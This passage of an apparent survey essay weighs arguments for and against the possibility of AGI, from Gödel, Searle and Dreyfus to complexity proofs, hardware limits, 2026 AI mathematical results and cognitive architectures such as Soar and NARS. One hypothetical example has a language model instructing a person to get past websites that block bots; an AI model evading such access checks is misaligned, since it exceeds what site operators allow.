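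Lucas later tried to shift the burden of proof. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, he said he would take a proposed model of the mind seriously only if its supporter guaranteed that it was consistent. But the mind could be a machine that nobody understands well enough to give such a guarantee. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine, an idealized computer, without being able to find out which one. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help work out the machine's G. They would still need to know that the machine was consistent.

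Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He believed the first alternative but didn't claim to have proved it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) sets out principles about truth and proof that seem to include everything Lucas's side assumes. These principles are enough to prove Gödel's either-or statement, but not that the mind surpasses every machine.

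Koellner also stresses that the debate concerns only the mathematical results of an idealized mind, free of human limitations. A real mathematician writes a finite number of proofs in a lifetime, and a computer could in principle print them all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that what matters is everything a person could do. But for most definitions of AGI, the relevant comparison is what people actually do.

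Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* quotes his conclusion that mathematicians do not establish truths by a ["knowably sound"]

 argument, a phrase that the 2020 paper takes from the second book. The word "knowably" matters, because mathematicians might be using a sound method without being able to know that it is sound, as Benacerraf's argument allows.

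Penrose went on to claim that consciousness arises from quantum processes, and that explaining it may require a revolution in physics. If the brain relies on processes that no algorithm can capture, an ordinary computer can't emulate it. But Chalmers points out that engineers might then build devices that use the same processes.

Lucas even concedes that if a machine became so complex that it could answer its own Gödel question, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer be a machine in his sense. People could then create new minds by building very complicated systems as well as by having children. Someone who accepts this can hardly claim that AGI is impossible.

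*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) challenges the argument in another way, by proving that standard arithmetic can establish its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended. A fixed procedure takes any derivation and constructs a proof that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction, and arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. Arithmetic still can't prove the single formula that logicians normally use to express consistency, but Artemov argues that this formula claims more than Hilbert meant. He concludes that machines don't have the blind spot that Lucas and Penrose describe. His conclusion depends on accepting his account of consistency, and a follower of Lucas could reply that G remains unprovable. The objection to Lucas's third step doesn't depend on Artemov's result.

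### Searle: the Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back excellent answers in Chinese. The person is following a program without understanding Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

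The argument's premise is that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument can't show that a computer would do badly at answering questions or at any other task. Chalmers observes that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent.

Turing had faced a similar objection from Professor Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal the brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. He imagined an examiner asking the machine why its poem compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine answering that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If the machine could keep giving answers like this, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss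 it. Searle's example is harder to answer in this way, because the person in the room can tell us that they don't understand Chinese.

Critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook, so that the whole system was in their head, and still not understand a word. The critics can say that the memorized program would amount to a second mind in the same head. That sounds strange, but intuitions about the case aren't very reliable, because a rulebook good enough for real conversation would be far too large for anyone to memorize.

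Some people still use these arguments against current AI. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on both the Chinese room and the Gödel argument to argue that today's kinds of neural network can't become AGI at any size, because they are incapable of genuine understanding. But a lack of understanding would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires understanding.

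### Dreyfus: skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the idea that intelligence consists of following rules. An experienced driver responds to traffic without consulting any, and nobody could write down rules for every situation. If computers can only follow explicit rules, they will never have this kind of skill.

Turing had considered a similar argument, using the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision can cause further trouble. Turing agreed that nobody could write a complete set of rules of conduct, but he distinguished these from laws of behavior, such as that a person squeaks when pinched. A driver can obey the laws that govern her neurons without knowing what they are, and failing to discover such laws would not show that there are none. As an example, Turing had written a short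 program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to use its earlier replies to predict its replies to new numbers.

In the IIIM essay, Wang treats Dreyfus's book as a source of one version of Lovelace's objection. The same reply applies, because a computer can follow rules at a low level without having a rule for each situation it meets.

According to Chalmers, Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. His argument was therefore about only one way of building AI. Engineers who train a neural network don't write rules for recognizing a face or finishing a sentence, so the success of LLMs supports Dreyfus's view of skill more than it refutes it. His argument has less force against Wang's NARS, whose built-in rules are for inference in general, not for specific skills such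 as driving.

### Which definitions the objections would defeat

Even a successful objection would rule out AGI only under some definitions:

| Objection | What it would make impossible | Definitions it would defeat | Definitions it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | Originality in any programmed machine | Wang's and Chollet's, which involve learning; Hassabis's, which involves original science | Any that require only routine work |
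| Lucas | A consistent formal system that matches an ideal mathematician | Solving every problem that a human mind could solve in principle | Most human work or tasks; Wang's; Legg and Hutter's |
| Penrose | Human mathematical insight in an ordinary computer | Any that require such insight from an ordinary computer | Any that a device using the brain's own physics could meet |
| Searle | Understanding that comes from running a program alone | Any that require understanding | All definitions based on performance |
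| Dreyfus | Human skill in a system of explicit rules | None, if the system can learn its skills in another way | All |
| Lack of a human body and life | Perfect imitation of a person | Strict behavioral definitions | Definitions by capability or principle |

Lucas's argument doesn't rule out AGI under several performance definitions, because they cover only "most" tasks. A machine that couldn't produce one obscure sentence of arithmetic might still do all paid work, and Lucas himself calls the question it can't answer "niggling" and "even trivial". Microsoft's definition, which requires AI to match humans at all tasks, is more vulnerable to his argument, but only if those tasks include everything an ideal mathematician could do.

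Wang partly accepts the argument from a human body and life. In the IIIM essay he agrees that a computer without them is unlikely to imitate human behavior perfectly and may never pass the Turing test, but this doesn't affect his own definition of intelligence, which isn't behavioral. He may concede too much, because the standard that Turing expected machines to reach by about 2000 was modest. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly. Lacking a human life is a much less serious obstacle to passing as a stranger for five minutes than to passing as someone's old friend for years. Turing also thought that a machine could learn without legs or eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

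## Whether AGI can be built in practice

Even if logic and physics allow AGI, people may never manage to build it. They might lack the mathematics, the training data or the computing power. Critics have based arguments on each of these limits, and some present theirs as proof that AGI will never exist.

### A brain that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists, so they don't appeal to a soul or anything else beyond physics. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being, so faster hardware would not help.

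Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks the book's argument into steps and disputes most of them:

| Landgrebe and Smith | Rapaport |
|---|---|
| The human brain is a complex system. | Perhaps, but AI has to reproduce cognition, which may not need a complex system. |
| Only software that emulates the brain could have human-level intelligence. | Many AI researchers want similar results and don't mind if a machine gets them in another way. |
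| Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict its behavior. | Nobody can do so perfectly with current mathematics, but partial models exist and better mathematics may come. |
| So AGI is impossible. | At most, perfect emulation is out of reach for now. |

In this argument, a complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, and equations describe it well. Rapaport objects that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those nobody can predict, which would make the third step true by definition. He adds that the book cites a textbook on complex systems that calls them "algorithmic".

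Landgrebe and Smith make the third step more precise with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which a fair coin multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent per round, kept up by a few very lucky players. But a player who starts with $100 has $90 after one win and one loss, and about $59 after five wins and five losses.

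Machine learning depends on averages too. A program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on past examples, and statistical theory guarantees similar results on new examples only if they occur with the same probabilities as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. In a conversation, for instance, the context and the speakers' intentions keep changing, so past conversations aren't a fair sample of future ones.

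The gamble doesn't establish this, because its odds never change. A program could learn the odds from past rounds and work out that repeatedly staking everything is a bad idea. Learning depends on whether the rules behind the data change, and by how much. A method can also lose its guarantee and still work. People have no guarantee in unfamiliar situations either, yet Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain responds to them adequately and without preparation.

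Rapaport's main reply is that the book uses "cannot" in two senses. Sometimes it means that nobody now knows how to model a complex system, and sometimes that no method could ever exist. Only the second would make AGI mathematically impossible. The book's example of such an impossibility is Turing's 1936 proof about which programs eventually stop, but the book contains no comparable proof about brains. It relies on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who ruled out the revolution in mathematics that models of complex systems would require. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have ruled out calculus in the same way.

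The 2026 paper partly supports his reading. Landgrebe and Smith now describe their position as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, though they still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

AGI may also not need a perfect model. The book asks for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would be satisfied if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He argues that all thinking depends on leaving things out, since someone who registered every detail of a street could never cross it. He cites Wang's definition, which makes insufficient knowledge part of intelligence. However, he doesn't think LLMs are enough, and expects AGI to need older methods of explicit reasoning as well as statistical learning.

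### Neural networks, physics and benchmarks

Supporters of neural networks often cite a 1989 theorem about networks with a single layer between input and output. If that layer is large enough, such a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behavior is a function from situations to responses, it seems that some network can produce it.

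Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find this network. The theorem also assumes a fixed range of inputs and a stable function, and they think human life has neither. The first point shows that the theorem doesn't prove AGI is achievable, but not that training must fail.

A second argument for AGI comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. (Because ordinary computers can't do this exactly for quantum systems, he had a quantum computer in mind.) Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

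- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- A simulation needs the right equations and a starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as for the brain's surroundings, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, so it couldn't predict an open environment.

The second answer is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of anyone, but it is weaker against a cruder emulation and doesn't apply to a machine that isn't a copy. The third answer requires the simulation to predict an open environment, which a brain can't do either. A simulation that did whatever the brain would do should count as equally intelligent, at least if intelligence is a matter of behavior.

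They also reject the evidence from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, became a standard way to compare models, and the best reported scores approached 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with non-public code, when it was released.

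Memorized solutions inflate the models' scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting programs that worked. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that part of the drop to 23 percent reflects harder tasks, and they concede that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

They do make a prediction that others can check. They expect better tests, with fresh material, to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.)

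### A proof that learning takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could solve the large cases. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

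The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples that each pair a situation with what a person did in it. From these she has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves suitably in new situations. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, reproduces the formal requirement:

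Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to a situation s, B_s is the set of suitable responses, and B is the set of all responses. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are suitable, a random guess succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as n, the size of the situations, increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. This standard is so low that if meeting it is intractable, building a real AGI by learning from people would seem hopeless.

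The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose someone has a source of labeled data. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Deciding which is true is intractable, on standard assumptions.
2. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would decide it. Run the method on the data and see whether the program it finds beats a coin.
3. So no fast method for her problem exists.

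Guerzhoy finds the error in the second step. The data in the first step can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, whereas Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behavior. The proof therefore shows that every learning method fails on *some* source of data, but to rule out AGI by learning, it would have to show that every method fails on human behavior.

He also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that computers can already learn. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and by 2012 neural networks could learn to classify them. The mathematics stays the same if "human behavior" is replaced by "ImageNet labels", so by this argument learning to classify the photographs would be intractable too, as would learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

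Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because a real engineer would have worse conditions than Dr. Ingenia. But they made her task harder in one respect, by requiring a method that works for every source of data. Human behavior has a lot of structure that a learner can use. Chess players, for example, almost always make legal moves. Learners fail on labels scrambled by a cryptographic function, which is designed to be hard to reverse, but nobody has shown that ordinary behavior resembles such data.

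Guerzhoy answers the objection that people can carry out such functions by hand. They would usually need pen and paper, he says, and a program that could see their working might learn the procedure much more easily. Most such procedures probably exist as code already. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. The proof could still be repaired, but that would require an exact mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has.

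### Whether any intelligence is general

The No Free Lunch theorem may seem to offer a shorter proof that no intelligence is truly general. Under the theorem, no learner does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen three zeros and must predict the next digit. If every possible continuation counts equally, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, and no method beats guessing, however much data the learner has seen.

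But people can't do well at every possible problem either, and a machine with abilities as broad as theirs would still meet most definitions of AGI.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a learner from doing well in the real world. Guerzhoy explains that a good model exists for any particular function a computer can calculate. Whether a learner finds it depends partly on its inductive biases, the built-in preferences that lead it to try some patterns before others. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs of natural scenes. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find biases that suit AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

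### Bodies and meaning

Another argument is that a program without a body can't understand anything, because symbols get their meaning from contact with the world, and that contact requires a body. Someone who learned Chinese only from a Chinese dictionary, for example, would connect symbols with other symbols but never with things.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept the first premise and reject the second. Grounding, in their terms, ties symbols to something outside the symbols that behaves consistently. Embodiment is presence in physical space. They define intelligence by four properties and argue that a digital agent could have them all:

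- **Motivation** requires ranking some states of the world above others, so it needs grounding, but the world can be digital.
- **Prediction** doesn't even need grounding, as LLMs show by predicting text.
- **Understanding causes** requires acting and observing the results, which an agent can do in any environment with stable rules.
- **Learning from experience** requires feedback and a way to improve. Programs that mastered chess and Go had both without having bodies.

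They imagine a language model that must earn a set amount of money online. It sells small programs and puts more effort into the ones that earn the most. A person transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but only on the model's instructions. The example is slightly awkward for their case because the model sometimes relies on a human body, but it shows how much goal-directed work needs nothing physical except a computer.

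They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definition. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on research suggesting that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when they speak of "grasping" an idea. People may come to understand abstract ideas this way, but it may not be the only way, and it is hard to tell from the human case alone.

Even if intelligence required a body, engineers could still build AGI as a robot. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect AI to achieve intelligence in embodied form first, because a sufficiently rich digital environment is hard to construct. A machine that meets OpenAI's definition will probably need a body anyway.

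### The cost of moving data

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers bases his case on the physical nature of computation. A processor can only work on data that has reached it, and moving data from memory takes time and energy. A faster processor therefore spends more of its time waiting for data, a problem called the von Neumann bottleneck. If better AI needs ever more computation, and chips can't deliver it at an affordable cost, progress will stop before AGI.

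The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) paired him with Dan Fu, a computer scientist who had written a reply. According to a summary by Fu's employer, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers use only a small part of what current chips can do, and he expects that designing software and hardware together could improve performance about tenfold. Together AI has an interest in this being true. The two positions are compatible, since chips can have a physical limit and still be far from it.

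Dettmers's conclusion depends on how much computation AGI needs, which nobody knows. A limit on chips rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computation than the limit allows, and a better method could reduce the amount needed. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't always need enormous amounts of energy. His argument is therefore better evidence about cost and timing than about whether AGI will ever exist.

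### Results that were not in the training data

In 2026 AI systems solved problems whose answers they could not have memorized. The best example is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he had found a proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

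The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

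MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof. He steered the search, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows that solutions can break down in finite time. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the company wrote this proof in Lean too. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

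*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web access, at a cost of less than $3 per problem, and 46 without it. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but when the specialists checked, they found errors in their own solutions.

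Memory still helped. Chandra and colleagues think the models have memorized much of the physics literature, because most did about as well without web access. But memory alone was not enough. One problem required a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation. Two weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas and got it wrong, while Astra adapted them correctly.

The evidence from physics has limits. Some specialists had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the solutions may have leaked. Each model attempted the set only once under each condition. The problems also extend known results by known methods, so solving them is weaker evidence of originality than the mathematical proofs are.

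### Which claims survive

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar token sequences has fared worst. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They could answer that mathematics is what they call a logic system, with fixed rules, and that Lean can check whether each step is valid. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that machines could handle a negotiation or a busy hospital ward. This answer preserves their main thesis, but they would have to give up the broader claim that machines can't go beyond their training material.

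No experiment can refute van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, since it is a statement about every possible source of data. But the new results make "decoys" a poor description of systems that help settle famous problems, unless the word means only that they don't think as people do. The theorem also covers only learning from examples of behavior. Ma and Narayanan cite research in which language models improved by producing their own training data and keeping what passed an outside check. A proof checker can supply such a check without human examples.

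The results also count against the view that advanced reasoning needs a body. Claude and Astra may have borrowed their grounding from the text of people who had bodies, but that would mean a machine can borrow enough to do research mathematics. The results don't affect the No Free Lunch theorem or most of Dettmers's argument, although the $3 price of a day of expert calculation shows that some valuable intellectual work is already well within the limits of hardware.

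None of this shows that people can build a machine that meets the more demanding definitions of AGI. Chandra and colleagues find that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related question when the original is too hard. They think agents still need human experts to set their direction, as Alpöge did for Claude. On the Remote Labor Index, where the work is less clearly specified, even the best model fell short on more than half of the projects.

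Landgrebe and Smith want tests whose material is changing and unpredictable, so that developers can't prepare for them. A year in an ordinary job would nearly meet these requirements, with new colleagues, revised rules and customers who change their minds. The thesis would be false if machines did such jobs as well as people, even if no one had a mathematical model of the brain. If machines kept failing at these jobs while solving harder problems in mathematics, the thesis would have the empirical support it now lacks.

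## Routes from theories and architectures of the mind

Long before LLMs existed, researchers were trying to build general intelligence from theories of how a mind works. They had to decide how to combine the parts of a mind, and Wang sorts their answers into three strategies: hybrid, integrated and unified.

Researchers who follow the hybrid strategy develop separate functions first and then connect them. A team building a household robot might take an existing vision program, a planner and a speech program, and write code to link them. The AI researcher Ronald Brachman argued for this kind of assembly in "More than the Sum of Its Parts". The main difficulty is compatibility. The vision program may report a 70 percent chance that there is a cup on the table, while the planner accepts only definite facts. Pennachin and Goertzel concluded in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*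 that simply joining modules from different schools of AI doesn't work. In their own project, Novamente, they had to reinvent most of the ideas they wanted to combine so that all of them could share one way of representing knowledge.

In the integrated strategy, designers start with a design for the whole mind, then fill each module with whatever techniques suit it. Allen Newell made the classic case for this strategy in his essay "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win". He complained that psychologists were settling one narrow question after another, but the answers weren't adding up to an account of the mind. The strategy is difficult because designers have to separate the mind's functions, specify each one and coordinate them, and a real mind may not divide neatly.

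Under the unified strategy, researchers extend a single core technique until it covers every function, with other programs as optional tools. Wang prefers this strategy because it is simpler and more coherent. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) also treats reasoning and learning as two aspects of one process. If so, building them separately would be a mistake. The risk is that no single technique can be extended to cover every function.

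### Soar's decision cycle

Soar is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, and a good example of the integrated strategy. John Laird of the University of Michigan has worked on it since the early 1980s. It has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for skills, facts and past experiences. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes how it chooses what to do next. Suppose a robot has to pick up a box on the other side of a room:

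1. **Input.** Information from the robot's sensors enters working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the situation fires, many of them at the same time. One rule works out that the box is too far away to grasp. Others propose possible actions, such as moving forward or turning, and others rate the proposals.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the ratings and picks one action.
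4. **Application.** Rules for the chosen action change working memory, for instance by adding a command to move forward.
5. **Output.** The command goes to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

An agent must complete each cycle within about 50 milliseconds to keep up with the world. Laird reports that Soar's cycles stay within this limit even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

Sometimes the rules don't lead to a decision. They may propose no action, or several with no basis for choosing among them, or the robot may have chosen an action, such as "clean the room", that no rule can carry out directly. In Soar, this is an impasse. Soar then creates a separate workspace, called a substate, and runs the same decision cycle there to resolve the impasse. A robot that can't choose between two doors might simulate going through each and compare where it ends up.

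Soar also learns from the impasse through a process called chunking. It traces which facts about the original situation led to the answer and turns them into the conditions of a new rule. The next time the robot faces those two doors, the rule fires immediately, without deliberation. However, Soar doesn't use chunking when a decision depended on numerical ratings, because the same reasoning might produce a different answer another time.

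Soar used to be closer to the unified strategy. Through version 8, it had one kind of long-term memory and one way of learning, chunking. Its developers later added memories for facts and experiences, and a way to learn from rewards, because they wanted agents to use all the knowledge available to them. This is some evidence that it is hard to build a whole mind with one technique, although it concerns only the technique Soar started with.

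The largest Soar system, TacAir-Soar, was built in the 1990s and used more than 8,000 rules to fly simulated missions for military training. It could change its mission in flight. A later agent, Rosie, has learned over 60 games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English, often in a single lesson. The instructions teach it which moves are legal and what words like "captured" mean in a particular game. Soar has also controlled more than 20 real robots, so Pennachin and Goertzel's early description of it as a "disembodied problem-solving tool" is no longer accurate.

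Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for humanlike agents. He gave it eight full passes, five partial ones and two failures, for having no sense of self and no large store of common sense. He doubted his own scores, because a few working examples can show that a capability exists without showing that it is broad enough for a general agent. He wrote that after 40 years it still felt as though essential elements were missing. The biggest gap he saw was the ability of an agent to start from its architecture and some innate knowledge and become competent by itself. Even Rosie doesn't get very far without close human guidance.

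### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's OpenCog also follows the integrated strategy. The project's hypothesis is that its design, fully built and run on a reasonably large network of computers, will produce general intelligence at the human level and eventually beyond. Its early work was much more modest, involving simple characters in virtual worlds and a small humanoid robot.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog. The paper argues that human-level AGI has many interdependent parts, and that simple architectures, including current LLMs and anything centered on them, will not achieve it. Hyperon is supposed to have the necessary breadth, and would develop by learning on its own and being taught by people. The hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns the complete design. If a partial version performs poorly, its developers can say that the missing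 parts were essential.

### How NARS weighs evidence

NARS takes the unified strategy. It treats no belief as certain. In *NAL Specification*, which sets out the system's logic, each belief has two numbers. If *w⁺* is the amount of evidence for a statement and *w* is the total amount for and against it, then

frequency = *w⁺* ÷ *w*

confidence = *w* ÷ (*w* + *k*)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. Confidence measures how stable the frequency would be if an amount *k* of new evidence arrived. The designer chooses *k*, and Wang calls it a "personality parameter" because no value is clearly the best.

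Suppose *k* = 1 and NARS is considering whether ravens are black. It knows of four ravens, three black and one white. A separate source then reports another black raven. NARS pools the two bodies of evidence by adding them up:

| Evidence | Black ravens | All ravens | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Second source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
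| Both together | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

If the fifth raven had been white, the frequency would have fallen to 0.6, but the confidence would still have risen to 0.83. Confidence depends only on the amount of evidence, whether or not it supports the statement, so it isn't the probability that the statement is true.

Pooling would be a mistake if the second source had only repeated a sighting from the first. To prevent this, NARS labels each belief with the serial numbers of the inputs it was derived from, and pools two beliefs only if their labels share no numbers. The labels have a maximum length, so the system can still miss an overlap between beliefs that rest on many inputs. Wang accepts this as an unavoidable consequence of limited resources.

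The value of *k* affects which answer NARS chooses. *Basic Inference*, one of Wang's teaching pages, compares a method that has worked *n* times out of *n* with one that has worked 19 times out of 20. NARS prefers the method with the higher expected future success, which is (*w⁺* + *k*/2) ÷ (*w* + *k*). With *k* = 1, it prefers the perfect record once *n* reaches 7. With *k* = 10, *n* must reach 16.

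NARS also draws new conclusions from pairs of beliefs. Suppose its beliefs are that swans are birds, that birds are animals and that swans swim, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It can deduce that swans are animals, with confidence 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It can also generalize that birds swim, but with confidence of only 0.81 ÷ 1.81, or about 0.45, because swans are one kind of bird among many. It can lower the frequency of this generalization when it gets evidence about ostriches.

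A statistician might object that this generalization ignores what share of birds are swans. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), which compares NARS with a probabilistic logic, notes that the NARS rule for the frequency of such a conclusion differs drastically from any statistical one. The advantage is that NARS can guess without information about how common anything is. The two logics often give similar results when those proportions are very uncertain, but ignoring good statistics when they are available seems wasteful.

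These rules do not determine which of many thousands of beliefs to use. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, explains that NARS gives each task, belief and concept a priority. At every step, it uses these priorities to pick a task and a related belief, applies a rule, and adds whatever follows to its memory. The system may therefore give a quick, rough answer to a question and a better one later. The logic has nine layers, from simple statements about categories up to time, action and self-monitoring, and all of them use the same process.

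### What NARS has learned to do

Most of the recent experiments with NARS borrow their methods from research on animal learning. *Machine Psychology* (2024) describes three tasks in which NARS had to learn from feedback which of two stimuli to choose. In the second task the conditions changed halfway through, and in the third the right choice depended on a further cue. NARS adapted in all three.

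*Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* shows how such learning begins. NARS receives blue on the left and green on the right as input, and has a goal, G, but no rule for reaching it. It randomly chooses the right side, and G follows. From this one success, it forms the rule that choosing the right when green is there leads to G, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.19. Further successes will strengthen the rule.

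People can also infer relations that nobody taught them. Someone who learns that A is the opposite of B and that B is the opposite of C can infer that A and C are the same. *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS* (Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse, 2025) demonstrates this ability in NARS. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* (Johansson and Hammer, 2026) reviews this line of work and describes this kind of inference as a cornerstone of human cognition. That may be right, but a laboratory task with a few abstract symbols is much simpler than ordinary human thought.

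*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how well other programs translate English reasoning problems into the language NARS uses. It includes only problems for which NARS reached the accepted answer from the translated version, so it can't show how often NARS reasons correctly.

### Copying the brain

Soar rests on the hypothesis that the mind has enough regularities above the level of neurons for engineers to reproduce it without simulating neurons. Researchers who copy the brain's structure are less willing to omit neurons from their models.

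Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) models one layer of cells in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Its developers describe the neocortex as "a memory system" rather than a computing system. Each input activates a small fraction of the model's cells. The model learns which patterns tend to follow which, predicts the next one, and signals an anomaly when the prediction fails. It keeps learning while it is in use.

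Brain emulation is far more ambitious because researchers would have to record the structure of a particular brain, work out how its cells and connections behave, and run the result on a computer. The second step is hard even for a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's neurons in 1986, but the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

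Emulation is attractive because an accurate enough copy of a brain would be intelligent even if nobody had a theory of intelligence. But without such a theory, it is hard to know which details can safely be left out. In a 2022 lecture, Wang questioned whether modeling the brain is necessary and warned against confusing inspiration with justification. The fact that the brain does something doesn't show that an intelligent machine has to do it too.

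### Computable versions of AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that nobody can build, has led to versions that a computer could run. Marcus Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs up to *l* bits long that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Among those proven not to overestimate their future reward, it follows the program with the highest estimate. According to Hutter, AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits.

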